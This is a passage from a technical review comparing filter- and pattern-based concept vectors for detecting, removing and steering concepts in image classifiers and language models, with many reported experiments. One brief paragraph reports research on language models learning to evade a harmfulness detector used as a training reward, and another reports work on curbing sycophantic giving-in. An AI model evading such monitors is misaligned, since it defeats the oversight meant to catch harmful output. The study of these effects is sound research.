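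Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the model with an extra term in its training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\nabla g(a(x)) \cdot h\bigr)^2 .$$

The extra term is the squared concept sensitivity averaged over the training images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The model can still represent timestamps, but the term penalizes it if its output depends on them. Computing the update requires differentiating a derivative, which standard software does with a second backward pass through the network.

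A classifier has one sensitivity $S_k$ per class, and RR-ClArC combines them with weights $m_k$ into the penalty $(\sum_k m_k S_k)^2$. Setting a weight to zero exempts that class from the correction. Delzer and Bender report that random weights of +1 and −1 worked better than fixed ones in the original work on RR-ClArC, probably because fixed weights let sensitivities cancel. For example, if a timestamp raises the score for melanoma by 1 and lowers the score for a harmless mole by 1, weights of 1 give a penalty of zero despite the strong effect. With independent random signs, the average penalty is $\sum_k S_k^2$, which is zero only if every sensitivity is zero.

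When training also changes the layers that produce the activations, the direction can go out of date, and the analyst then has to estimate it again.

### Why the penalty needs the pattern

Fel and colleagues use a linear head to show why the choice of vector matters. If $g(a) = u \cdot a + b$, the gradient is $u$ for every image. Adding the concept shifts the activation by $s$, which changes the output by $u \cdot s$, so the concept has no effect on the output exactly when $u \cdot s = 0$. A strong penalty using the concept vector $h$ makes $u \cdot h$ zero. This also makes $u \cdot s$ zero if $h$ is parallel to $s$, but not necessarily if $h$ is a filter that points in another direction.

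In the example with a distractor at 45 degrees, the concept's shift is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −0.5). A head with weights (0.5, 1) is at right angles to the filter, so its penalty is zero, but adding the concept raises the head's output by 0.5.

The filter-based penalty can even make a head depend on a concept it previously ignored. A head with weights (0, 1) ignores the concept, but its dot product with the filter is −0.5, so the penalty is not zero. Minimising that penalty alone by gradient descent moves the weights along the filter to (0.4, 0.8), where the head responds to the concept. With the pattern (1, 0), the penalty would have been zero from the start and the head would not have changed.

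If $\varphi$ is the angle between the CAV and the concept's shift, a head at right angles to the CAV can still respond to the concept with up to $\sin\varphi$ times the largest response possible for a head of that length. The limit is 45 per cent for an angle of 27 degrees and 89 per cent for 63 degrees. If the shortcut helps to predict the training labels, training on the task loss favours a head that keeps as much of this response as the penalty allows. The same limit applies to pattern-CAVs, so an error of 5 degrees leaves at most 9 per cent of the largest response, but the 45-degree error in the example of band-aids and rulers would leave up to 71 per cent.

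The condition $u \cdot s = 0$ does not depend on the features' units, because multiplying a feature by a constant multiplies its shift by that constant and divides its gradient by it. A penalty based on the full-length difference of means therefore has the same value in any units. Scaling the vector to length 1 makes the penalty's strength depend on the units, but the penalty is still zero at the same solutions. If the penalty uses a filter instead, the solutions at which it is zero also depend on the units.

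Fel and colleagues also compare the squared gradient with six other penalties. Some of these measure how much the output changes when the activation's projection onto $h$ is deleted, disturbed with noise or swapped with that of another image. For a linear head, all seven penalties equal $(u \cdot h)^2$ times a positive constant. They prove that if at least one head minimises the task loss without using the direction, then any of the penalties, at any strength above zero, selects exactly such heads. The penalty then only has to separate heads that fit the training labels equally well. If using the direction allows a lower task loss, a finite penalty only reduces the model's dependence on it.

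For nonlinear heads, the penalties can differ. Suppose the output is $a_1 - 1$ when the first feature, $a_1$, is above 1, and zero otherwise. For an image with $a_1 = 0$, the gradient is zero, so the RR-ClArC penalty is zero. But a shortcut that raises $a_1$ by 2 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Swapping in the value of $a_1$ from an image with the shortcut would reveal this effect.

### What is left after removing a direction

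A short calculation shows what a linear readout can still detect after a projection. Removing a direction $q$ of length 1 from the activations changes their covariance with the concept label to

$$\mathrm{cov}(a', t) = (I - q q^\top)\,\mathrm{cov}(a, t) .$$

The covariance on the right is a multiple of the difference of means, $\Delta$, so the result is zero only if $q$ is parallel to $\Delta$. In that case, no weighted sum of the features is linearly correlated with the label. If $q$ is a filter with a different direction, some covariance remains, and another linear classifier can use it.

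A filter is the best vector for reading a concept, but removing its direction doesn't fully remove the concept. In the 45-degree example, this projection changes the concept's shift from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4). The best linear readout has an AUC of 0.79 before the projection and 0.61 after it. Removing the direction of the difference of means instead would lower the AUC to 0.5, which is chance.

One remedy, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a new classifier after each projection, removes its direction too, and repeats until no classifier succeeds. Each round also deletes whatever else the network represented along that direction, so in the two-feature example, a second round would leave nothing.

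Removing $\Delta$ takes only one step, but it equalises only the averages. If a shortcut made a feature more variable without changing its average, the covariance with the label would already be zero, and later nonlinear layers could still use the difference in variability. The calculation also assumes an accurate $\Delta$, but with few examples the projection removes the sample's difference of means and leaves a small part of the true one.

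### Orthogonal projection and LEACE

The direction to subtract has to be $\Delta$, but there is a choice in how much of it to subtract from each activation. Let $\bar a$ be the average activation and let $r$ be any vector with $r \cdot \Delta = 1$. The change

$$a' = a - \bigl(r \cdot (a - \bar a)\bigr)\,\Delta$$

removes all covariance with the label, because the amount it subtracts has exactly the covariance needed to cancel the original. An orthogonal projection, as in P-ClArC, uses $r = \Delta / \lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, instead uses

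$$r = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This $r$ is the Fisher filter, scaled so that $r \cdot \Delta = 1$. LEACE therefore uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, and the pattern as the direction in which to subtract it.

Of all the possible choices of $r$, the one LEACE uses changes the activations least on average. The mean squared change is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\, r^\top \Sigma\, r$, and the Fisher filter minimises this for a fixed $r \cdot \Delta$. In the 45-degree example, the orthogonal projection sets the first feature to a constant, with a mean squared change of 1.25. LEACE replaces the first feature with half of the second, plus a constant, with a mean squared change of 1. It keeps the part of the first feature that is predictable from the second, which comes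 from the distractor, not the concept.

Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE also has the same effect on the network whatever the units of the activations. The amount it subtracts is the score of a filter, which stays the same in any units, and $\Delta$ changes as the activations do. An orthogonal projection depends on lengths and right angles, which a change of units can alter.

Suppose the concept's shift is (1, 1) and an activation differs from the reference point by (2, 0). The orthogonal projection changes this difference to (1, −1). If we multiply the first feature by ten, project, and then divide that feature by ten, the result is about (0.02, −1.98). A head that uses only the first feature would output 1 without the rescaling and 0.02 with it, for the same network and image.

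The two results differ by a multiple of (1, 1), the concept's shift, so a head that doesn't respond to the shift would give the same output for both. The choice of method matters most when the analyst inserts the projection without fine-tuning the head. LEACE needs the inverse covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate and store for a layer with 100,000 features, while an orthogonal projection needs only the two averages.

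### Unlearning timestamps, brightness and band-aids

Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC to correct four networks that had learned shortcuts, once with each type of CAV. The three shortcuts were the timestamps and the brightness from their alignment tests, and real band-aids in some of the skin photographs. They corrected the convolutional networks at one of the last three convolutional layers, and the vision transformer at its last fully connected layer.

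They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with the shortcut added to all of them. For the band-aids, they cut real ones out of other photographs and pasted them in. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on the images with the shortcut:

| Network and shortcut | Uncorrected | Lasso | Logistic | Ridge | SVM | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 28 | 30 | 37 | 31 | 36 | 69 |
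| VGG16, brightness | 50 | 55 | 63 | 61 | 70 | 75 |
| VGG16, band-aid | 75 | 76 | 78 | 76 | 78 | 79 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 51 | 58 | 69 | 58 | 68 | 71 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 48 | 53 | 55 | 52 | 55 | 59 |
| ResNet50, band-aid | 82 | 82 | 83 | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55 | 64 | 67 | 67 | 65 | 72 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46 | 70 | 75 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
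| Vision transformer, timestamp | 67 | 67 | 72 | 66 | 61 | 73 |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 38 | 39 | 62 | 48 | 48 | 61 |
| Vision transformer, band-aid | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

The difference was largest for VGG16 and timestamps. The pattern-CAV raised accuracy from 28 to 69 per cent, while the best filter-CAV reached only 37. Accuracy on clean images fell from 82 to 80 per cent. The researchers also used heatmaps to measure how much of the network's score came from the part of the image with the timestamp. This share fell from 62 to 26 per cent with the pattern-CAV, and to between 54 and 60 per cent with the filter-CAVs.

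Correcting VGG16's brightness shortcut with the SVM's vector left the network about equally accurate on bright and normal X-rays (70 and 69 per cent), but its accuracy on normal X-rays had been 78 per cent before the correction. This drop would be expected if the SVM's vector partly pointed along features that the network needed for the task. The network corrected with the pattern-CAV stayed at 78 per cent on normal X-rays and reached 75 per cent on bright ones.

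The pattern-CAV's gains over the best filter were smaller in the other convolutional networks. In ResNet50 it gained two points for timestamps, which was not statistically significant, and four for brightness. In EfficientNet-B0 it gained five points for timestamps and none for brightness. In the vision transformer, logistic regression did about as well as the pattern-CAV, with 72 against 73 per cent for timestamps and 62 against 61 for brightness. The SVM's vector made that network worse on timestamped images than it was without correction. The pattern-CAV's advantage over the best filter therefore depends heavily on the network, and a result from one network, such as VGG16, is a poor guide to others.

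Even the best corrections were often incomplete. ResNet50 was still 13 points less accurate on timestamped images than on clean ones, and 19 points less accurate on bright X-rays than on normal ones.

For the real band-aids, all the vectors gave similar accuracies. Pahde and colleagues point out that ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0 hardly relied on band-aids, since pasting one in lowered their accuracy by only about five points. None of the corrections removed much of this gap, some of which may come from pasted band-aids covering part of the lesion rather than from a shortcut. In VGG16, where the original gap was eight points, the methods differed in their heatmaps. The share of the score that came from the band-aid fell from 51 to 31 per cent with the pattern-CAV, but only to 43 per cent with the best filter.

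Pahde and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the corrected networks, using the ground-truth concept direction, and reported their distance from 0.5. By this measure, logistic regression corrected VGG16 for timestamps significantly better than the pattern-CAV did (0.07 against 0.10), although its network was 32 points less accurate on timestamped images. The uncorrected network's distance was only 0.14, even though timestamps reduced its accuracy by 54 points. The accuracies are better evidence here because a TCAV score counts only signs, so it can be near 0.5 when a strong effect is positive for some images and negative for others.

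### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the training data do not show which feature is the shortcut. They made their own version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In all 2,066 training images, landbirds appear on land and waterbirds on water, so a model can fit the labels perfectly by recognising only the background. The test set shows 256 other birds on both backgrounds. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

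The network was DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, with a small classifier on top. The researchers computed the background vector from the 64 matched pairs (128 images), without labels for the type of bird. They then trained with each of the seven penalties. When they trained the whole network, they recomputed the vector from the same pairs every 100 steps.

Ordinary training of the whole network gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6 per cent. Adding a penalty on the final representation raised it to between 93 and 97.7 per cent, depending on the type of penalty, and a penalty at an intermediate layer raised it to between 85.9 and 93.8 per cent. Training only the classifier, with DINOv2 kept fixed, gave more than 94 per cent with all seven penalties. Orthogonal projection, LEACE and INLP did about equally well in that setting, so a good direction can also be used without a penalty.

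This result depends on the pairs. Background and type of bird always go together in the training images, so a difference of means computed from those images would have represented both. Penalising it would have discouraged the model from using the bird as well as the background.

In a separate test with DINOv2 fixed, Fel and colleagues compared directions from the continuum regression family, starting at the Fisher filter ($\gamma = 0$). They estimated each direction on the validation set and trained classifiers with a penalty on it. With the Fisher filter, worst-group accuracy was only about 61 per cent for a linear classifier and 63 per cent for a nonlinear one, lower than with a vector from logistic regression. Accuracy rose quickly as $\gamma$ approached 1, where the direction is the difference of means. It stayed about level until $\gamma = 2$, then fell as the directions approached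 the principal component.

Fel and colleagues attribute the poor result at the Fisher end to the filter, which tends to pick directions in which activations vary little. Penalising such a direction still lets the classifier use the ones in which the background causes large changes. Sampling error may also have contributed, because an unpenalised filter will fit many accidental details when the validation set has 512 images and the representation has 384 features. A filter estimated from far more images might do better than 61 per cent, though the argument about the linear head would still apply.

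The nonlinear classifier gained about 1.5 points near $\gamma = 1.5$ compared with the difference of means. For the linear classifier, the plateau was flat. Fel and colleagues still use the difference of means because it is the only direction on the plateau with a simple formula. The plateau also suggests that moderate errors towards high-variance directions harm a correction less than errors towards the filter.

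The same kind of penalty has worked in language models. Fel and colleagues took conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer, and computed the difference of means between 2,217 cases where the model gave in and 2,489 where it did not. They then penalised this direction while training the model on people's or other models' preferences. Without the penalty, this training normally made the model give in more often. With it, the model still learned the other skills, but its tendency to give in stayed close to the original level. The results were similar in models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

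### Compared with other ways of correcting a model

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three methods that do not use CAVs:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common.
- Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to the combinations on which the model does worst.
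- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the model's prediction, has an expert label them, and adds those in which only the shortcut changed to the training data.

The researchers tested conditions that are realistic for medicine and hard for every method. Most of the datasets had 800 training images, with as few as eight for a rare combination of class and shortcut. In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut matched the class in 98 per cent of the images. In the "asymmetric" versions, it was strongly associated with only one of the two classes. The shortcuts were the background brightness behind coloured squares, the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling people, gender in a task about blond hair, and the colour cast of images from different hospitals in a cancer task (Camelyon17). The researchers also used an unaltered dataset of ovarian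 follicles, in which the shortcut was the follicle's size.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, when the methods had correct labels for the shortcut:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 91.5 |
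| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 86.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

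Average accuracy over the nine datasets rose from 64.7 per cent to 75.2 with P-ClArC and 78.9 with RR-ClArC. Both did better than DFR (68.8) and Group DRO (71.3), but not as well as CFKD (84.1). CFKD had the advantage of an expert, in this study a model trained on unbiased data, that judged four altered versions of every image. But unlike the ClArC methods, it doesn't need labels for the shortcut.

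CAV-based correction did not always help. On the asymmetric cancer images, RR-ClArC raised the worst group's accuracy from 42 to 55 per cent but slightly lowered average accuracy, while DFR raised average accuracy by more than six points. On the follicles, DFR and CFKD both beat the two ClArC methods. Both ClArC methods had difficulty with gender, gaining no more than 2.4 points in average accuracy on the blond-hair task. Gender shows in many features, such as beards, make-up and chin shape, and one direction may not capture them all.

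RR-ClArC was also the method most sensitive to the labels. When Delzer and Bender replaced the correct shortcut labels with labels from the clustering tool SpRAy, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell to 68.8 per cent, below the uncorrected model's 72.5 per cent. P-ClArC reached 78.3 per cent with SpRAy labels. On the symmetric smiling task, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 68.7 to 57.0 per cent.

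Label errors cannot explain all of this variation. On the symmetric squares, the SpRAy labels nearly matched the correct ones, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy rose from 79.6 to 86.8 per cent. The researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on validation images, and in most datasets each rare combination had only two such images. Differences of several points between methods may therefore be due to chance.

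The study does not show whether pattern-CAVs correct models better than filter-CAVs, because Delzer and Bender tuned the type of vector along with the other settings. They had so few validation images that this choice was unreliable. An analyst with a similarly small dataset could choose the type of vector in advance on theoretical grounds and use the validation images to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty, which theory does not determine.

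## Which vector is better for detecting a concept, and which for changing it?

A filter-CAV is usually better for detecting a concept, and theory supports this choice. The difference of means, or a vector close to it, has mostly been better for changing what a language model does, but this choice rests on experiments that don't all agree.

### The best detector for Gaussian activations

Suppose that activations with and without the concept follow Gaussian distributions with different averages but the same covariance $\Sigma_W$. The best score for telling the groups apart is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an activation is with the concept and without it. In its logarithm, the squared terms of the two distributions cancel, which leaves

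$$\log \frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)} = \Delta^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}\, a + \text{constant} .$$

This is the score of the Fisher filter. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more of the concept examples at the same rate of false alarms. The Fisher filter therefore has the highest AUC any detector can achieve, linear or nonlinear.

For Gaussian groups with covariances $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, the AUC of any weight vector $w$ is

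$$\mathrm{AUC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{w^\top(\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_-)\,w}}\right) .$$

In the example with a distractor at 45 degrees, this gives 0.76 for the difference of means and 0.79 for the filter. If the two covariances differ, a nonlinear detector can do better, but the best linear one is still the Fisher filter for groups of equal size, $(\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_-)^{-1}\Delta$.

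The gap can be much larger in real networks. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker detected truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with the ridge filter, $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$. The best filters had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average within-class variance per feature. It was worse when $\lambda$ was much smaller, because there were fewer training texts than features, which made the estimated covariance unreliable.

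The theorem assumes that new activations come from the same distributions as the training examples, so a filter can lose its advantage when the distractors change. The band-aid filter, (1, −1), cancels brightness, but a new distractor that affects only the second feature would change the filter's score but not that of the pattern-CAV, (1, 0).

A model trained against a detector may also learn to evade it. To make language models less harmful, Fel and colleagues trained them with a reward based on a concept score. At the same level of usefulness, the models were less harmful when the score came from a difference of means computed on a frozen copy of the original model than when it came from probes that the researchers kept updating. Both the type of vector and the updating differed, so this doesn't show that a difference of means detects harmfulness better.

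### Predicting from concept scores

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model replaces the last part of a trained network with a linear classifier that uses only concept scores. The analyst computes a CAV for each named concept, projects each activation onto the CAVs to get the scores, and trains the classifier on them. The prediction is a weighted sum of scores for concepts such as "irregular border" or "dark spots". Pahde and colleagues recommend filter-CAVs for these models, because the classifier needs scores that reliably indicate which concepts are present.

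In the band-aid photographs, for example, the filter's score separates the two groups perfectly, but no threshold on the pattern's score does.

Adding more concepts can recover the missing information but makes the model harder to interpret. If the bottleneck also contains a pattern-based score for brightness, along (1, 1), the final classifier can reproduce the filter by doubling the band-aid score and subtracting the brightness score. However, someone reading the classifier's weights would conclude that dark photographs count as evidence for the diagnosis, when the negative weight only removes noise from the band-aid score. Filters avoid this by cancelling the noise within each score.

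In transformers, an analyst also has to decide how to combine scores from different tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image). Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that many tokens belonging to a concept score no higher than unrelated ones. For materials and surfaces in photographs, at most about 40 per cent of the concept's tokens scored higher than 98 per cent of tokens from images without it. Detecting concepts from only the highest-scoring tokens worked much better than averaging over all tokens. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, it raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed detections and false alarms, from 0.67 to 0.83.

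Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite. Using only the highest-scoring token of each text lowered the AUC in all six combinations of model and concept, by up to 0.10. But they had fitted their filters to the last token, and such filters may not work well on other tokens. Analysts should therefore apply a vector to the same kind of token they fitted it to.

### Steering with the same side effects

Steering a model more strongly usually changes the target behaviour more, but it also disturbs the model's other behaviour. Comparing two vectors at the same length could therefore favour the more disruptive one.

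Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by comparing the vectors at strengths that caused the same average change in the model's next-word predictions after 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the change in the probability of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. They measured the effect on sentiment as the change in the odds of positive rather than negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

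The researchers tested the difference of means and 13 ridge filters, with penalties from very small to very large. The table shows some of the effects as percentages of the effect of the difference of means. The penalties are multiples of the average within-class variance. For the last column, they made the texts used to compute the vectors more similar to the steering prompts.

| Concept and model | Penalty 1 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1, matched texts |
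|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 21 | 74 | 100 | 29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25 | 80 | 112 | 19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64 | 107 | 103 | 130 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76 | 121 | 129 | 22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79 | 142 | 151 | 34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100 | 127 | 116 | 54 |

The best detectors had penalties of about 1 to 3, and the best steering filters had penalties between 10 and 316, so in every row the best steering vector was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was. This was also true with matched texts, even for truthfulness in Gemma, where the filter with a penalty of 1 steered better than the difference of means. There, the change of prompt had cut the effect of the difference of means by two thirds.

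Sadeghi and Becker repeated the main test at ten layers of each model. Steering worked better with vectors closer to the difference of means in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference of means had almost no effect. The 60 results come from only three models and two concepts, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests.

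It is less clear whether the difference of means itself is the best choice. For sentiment, the vectors that steered best on half of the test reviews lay between the best detector and the difference of means. On the other half, they steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56 to 31 per cent in Qwen. For truthfulness, there was a clear gain at some layers, but not at the main one. An analyst who needs the strongest effect could test a few intermediate vectors, but the best penalty for one prompt may not work for another.

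The gap between the two vectors was smaller for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know" and counted how many of the models' uncertain wrong answers became abstentions. In LLaMA, the difference of means raised abstentions by 44 percentage points and the best detector by 32. In Qwen the gains were 30 and 28 points, and in Gemma both were 18. The best detectors for this concept had penalties between 3 and 32, so they were fairly close to the difference of means.

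### Why the best detector can be a weak push

A simple model explains most of the steering results. It assumes that only the part of the push along $\Delta$ affects the behaviour. A filter's effect relative to the difference of means is then its cosine similarity to $\Delta$ multiplied by how much harder it can push for the same side effects. Near the best detector, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and the filter could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so the model predicts about a third to two thirds of the difference of means' effect. Across the whole range of vectors, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.91 to 1.00.

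The model underestimated the intermediate vectors for sentiment, which means that pushes at right angles to $\Delta$ also had an effect. That is possible because the result of a push depends on the gradient $\nabla$ of the target behaviour, and the gradient need not be parallel to the concept's shift. If a small push $w$ has side effects of size $w^\top F w$ for some matrix $F$, then the vector with the largest effect for a given amount of side effects is

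$$w \ \propto\ F^{-1} \nabla .$$

This is neither the Fisher filter nor the difference of means, except by coincidence. Predicting how the model would react to a more positive text still requires the direction in which positive texts move the activations, but another vector may be better if the only goal is the most positive output with the least disturbance. The fact that a vector steers well is therefore weak evidence that it matches the concept's true shift.

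### How different and how stable the vectors are

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared weights and averages in a large set of classifiers. They took the reasoning that a model writes before answering a question and copied the activation at each token into a second run, in which they told the model to answer immediately. They labelled each activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not.

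They trained a logistic regression to predict this label for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, which gave 150 classifiers. They also converted each classifier's weights into a pattern with the covariance method of Haufe and colleagues. The median cosine similarity between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models. The median between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B (an angle of about 73 degrees) and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B (about 77 degrees).

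The similarity of 0.99 is reassuring for analysts who have a classifier but no labels, since penalties and fitting errors could have spoiled the conversion. It is not independent evidence that the difference of means is the right direction. When a logistic regression has no penalty, its predicted probabilities $\hat p$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{cov}(a, \hat p) = \mathrm{cov}(a, t) ,$$

and the right-hand side is a multiple of the difference of means. The conversion uses the classifier's scores instead of its probabilities, but the two rise together. A classifier with a small penalty should therefore return nearly the difference of means, whatever the true concept direction is.

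The weights also varied more between training sets than the difference of means did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each classifier five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference of means. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so vectors from entirely separate questions would probably differ more.

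Said and colleagues did use separate data, because the two halves of their texts had no topics in common. The texts were pairs of pleased and annoyed messages. The table gives the cosine similarity between the vectors from the two halves, as a range over the four language models, for activations at the last token:

| Language | Difference of means | Logistic regression weights | Classification accuracy |
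|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.68 | 97 to 100% |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.15 to 0.33 | 77 to 87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | −0.02 to 0.18 | 63 to 74% |

Averages were more stable than weights but still unreliable in Yoruba. The similarity was lowest for the smallest Gemma model, at 0.10. For this model, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 depending on which topics were used to choose the layer and which to test it.

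If the sampling errors in the two halves are independent and nearly at right angles to the signal, and the vectors from the two halves have a cosine similarity of $r$, then the vector from all the test messages has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ with the vector that unlimited data would give. This is 0.96 (an angle of 15 degrees) for $r = 0.87$ and 0.43 (65 degrees) for $r = 0.10$.

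Said and colleagues stress that classifiers could still predict sentiment in Yoruba better than chance. But the classifiers were also much less accurate in Yoruba, so a weak signal could explain both results. The cause of the weak signal is uncertain, because the models' tokenizers break Yoruba words into more pieces than English ones, and the models have probably also seen less Yoruba in training.

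A stable vector can also represent the wrong thing. In one Yoruba test that averaged activations over all tokens, the vectors from the two halves had a similarity of 0.94 at an early layer of the model AfroLlama. But the vector also had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

### Conceptors as an alternative to a single vector

Some methods that don't use a single vector have steered better than differences of means. A conceptor, an idea that Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2014, is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies a lot and shrinks the others. If $R$ is the covariance of the activations, the conceptor is

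$$C = R\,(R + \lambda I)^{-1} .$$

Along a principal direction with variance $r$, it keeps a fraction $r/(r+\lambda)$ of the activation. With $\lambda = 1$, this fraction is 90 per cent for a variance of 9 and 9 per cent for a variance of 0.1.

In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether conceptors computed from pairs of opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment, could strengthen the view or feeling a text already expressed. They steered five language models on 596 texts about sentiment, politics and depression. Another language model then judged whether each steered response expressed the target view or feeling more strongly than the unsteered one, and ties did not count as wins.

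| Method | Wins against no steering |
|---|---|
| Full conceptor | 47% |
| Conceptor with one direction | 50% |
| Adding the difference of means | 13% |
| Adding the average of all the activations | 14% |
| Amplifying what lies along the difference of means | 12% |
| Asking for stronger expression in the prompt | 74% |
| Giving eight examples in the prompt | 75% |

Both conceptors beat the three mean-based methods in every combination of model and target. This is good evidence that a difference of means is not always the best way to change a model's text. The conceptor with one direction did slightly better than the full one, so the advantage did not depend on using many directions. The one-direction conceptor uses the direction in which the pooled activations vary most, which can be far from the difference of means.

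The result is not evidence for filter-CAVs, which were not tested. It also measures something different from the experiments of Sadeghi and Becker, because the judge looked for stronger expression of the concept and the win rate does not subtract side effects. An analyst who can change the prompt has little reason to use any of the steering methods for this purpose.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also found a case where a single direction was better. They proved that a conceptor fitted to two opposite groups is the sum of three parts. One part depends on the gap between the group averages and acts only along $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$, which is the ridge filter. In 25 of 30 comparisons, this part alone predicted a text's group better than the conceptor's 20 leading directions did.

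### When one vector does not fit every input

Steering vectors often work on average, but on some inputs they fail or do the opposite of what was intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 master's thesis by Joschka Braun, studied difference-of-means steering vectors for 36 behaviours of the chat model Llama 2. Each behaviour had a set of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour.

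Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training pairs all shifted the activations in similar directions. Pahde and colleagues measured the same kind of similarity in image classifiers, using pairs of images instead of pairs of answers. If the similarity is low, the average shift describes few of the inputs well, and more training data won't help.

Steering also worked better for behaviours where the difference of means clearly separated the two kinds of answers. Behaviours that are easier to detect therefore tend to be easier to steer, even though the best detector of a given behaviour is usually not the best vector for steering it. A clear separation suggests that the model represents the behaviour along one direction, which makes both tasks easier.

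Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompts. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall. This fits the argument above that successful steering does not identify a unique concept direction.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found a more extreme case of variation between inputs. For each question, they subtracted half the average of its failed activations from the average of its recovering ones. Before the model answered, they turned its activation to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent in LLaMA and from 52 to 86 per cent in Qwen, higher than when the models wrote out their reasoning. When they instead used the average direction for a whole task, accuracy was 46 per cent in LLaMA and 50 per cent in Qwen, no better than without steering.

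These gains are not available for new questions, because the labels that define each direction depend on knowing the correct answer. The experiment also did not test classifier weights as steering vectors. But it shows that good directions can exist for individual inputs even when their average is useless, so steering may still be possible when a difference of means fails.

### Encoders and decoders

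The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier, which learn their features without concept labels, also need one vector for detecting and another for changing. In a common design, the encoder vector $e_j$ determines how strongly feature $j$ is present, and the decoder vector $d_j$ adds it to the reconstruction:

$$z_j = \max(0,\ e_j \cdot a + b_j), \qquad \hat a = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + c .$$

The encoder vector acts as a filter and the decoder vector as a pattern. For fixed feature strengths $z_j$, regressing the activation on all the strengths at once gives the decoder vectors that minimise the reconstruction error. This is the same regression that separated the effects of band-aids and rulers, with learned features in place of labels.

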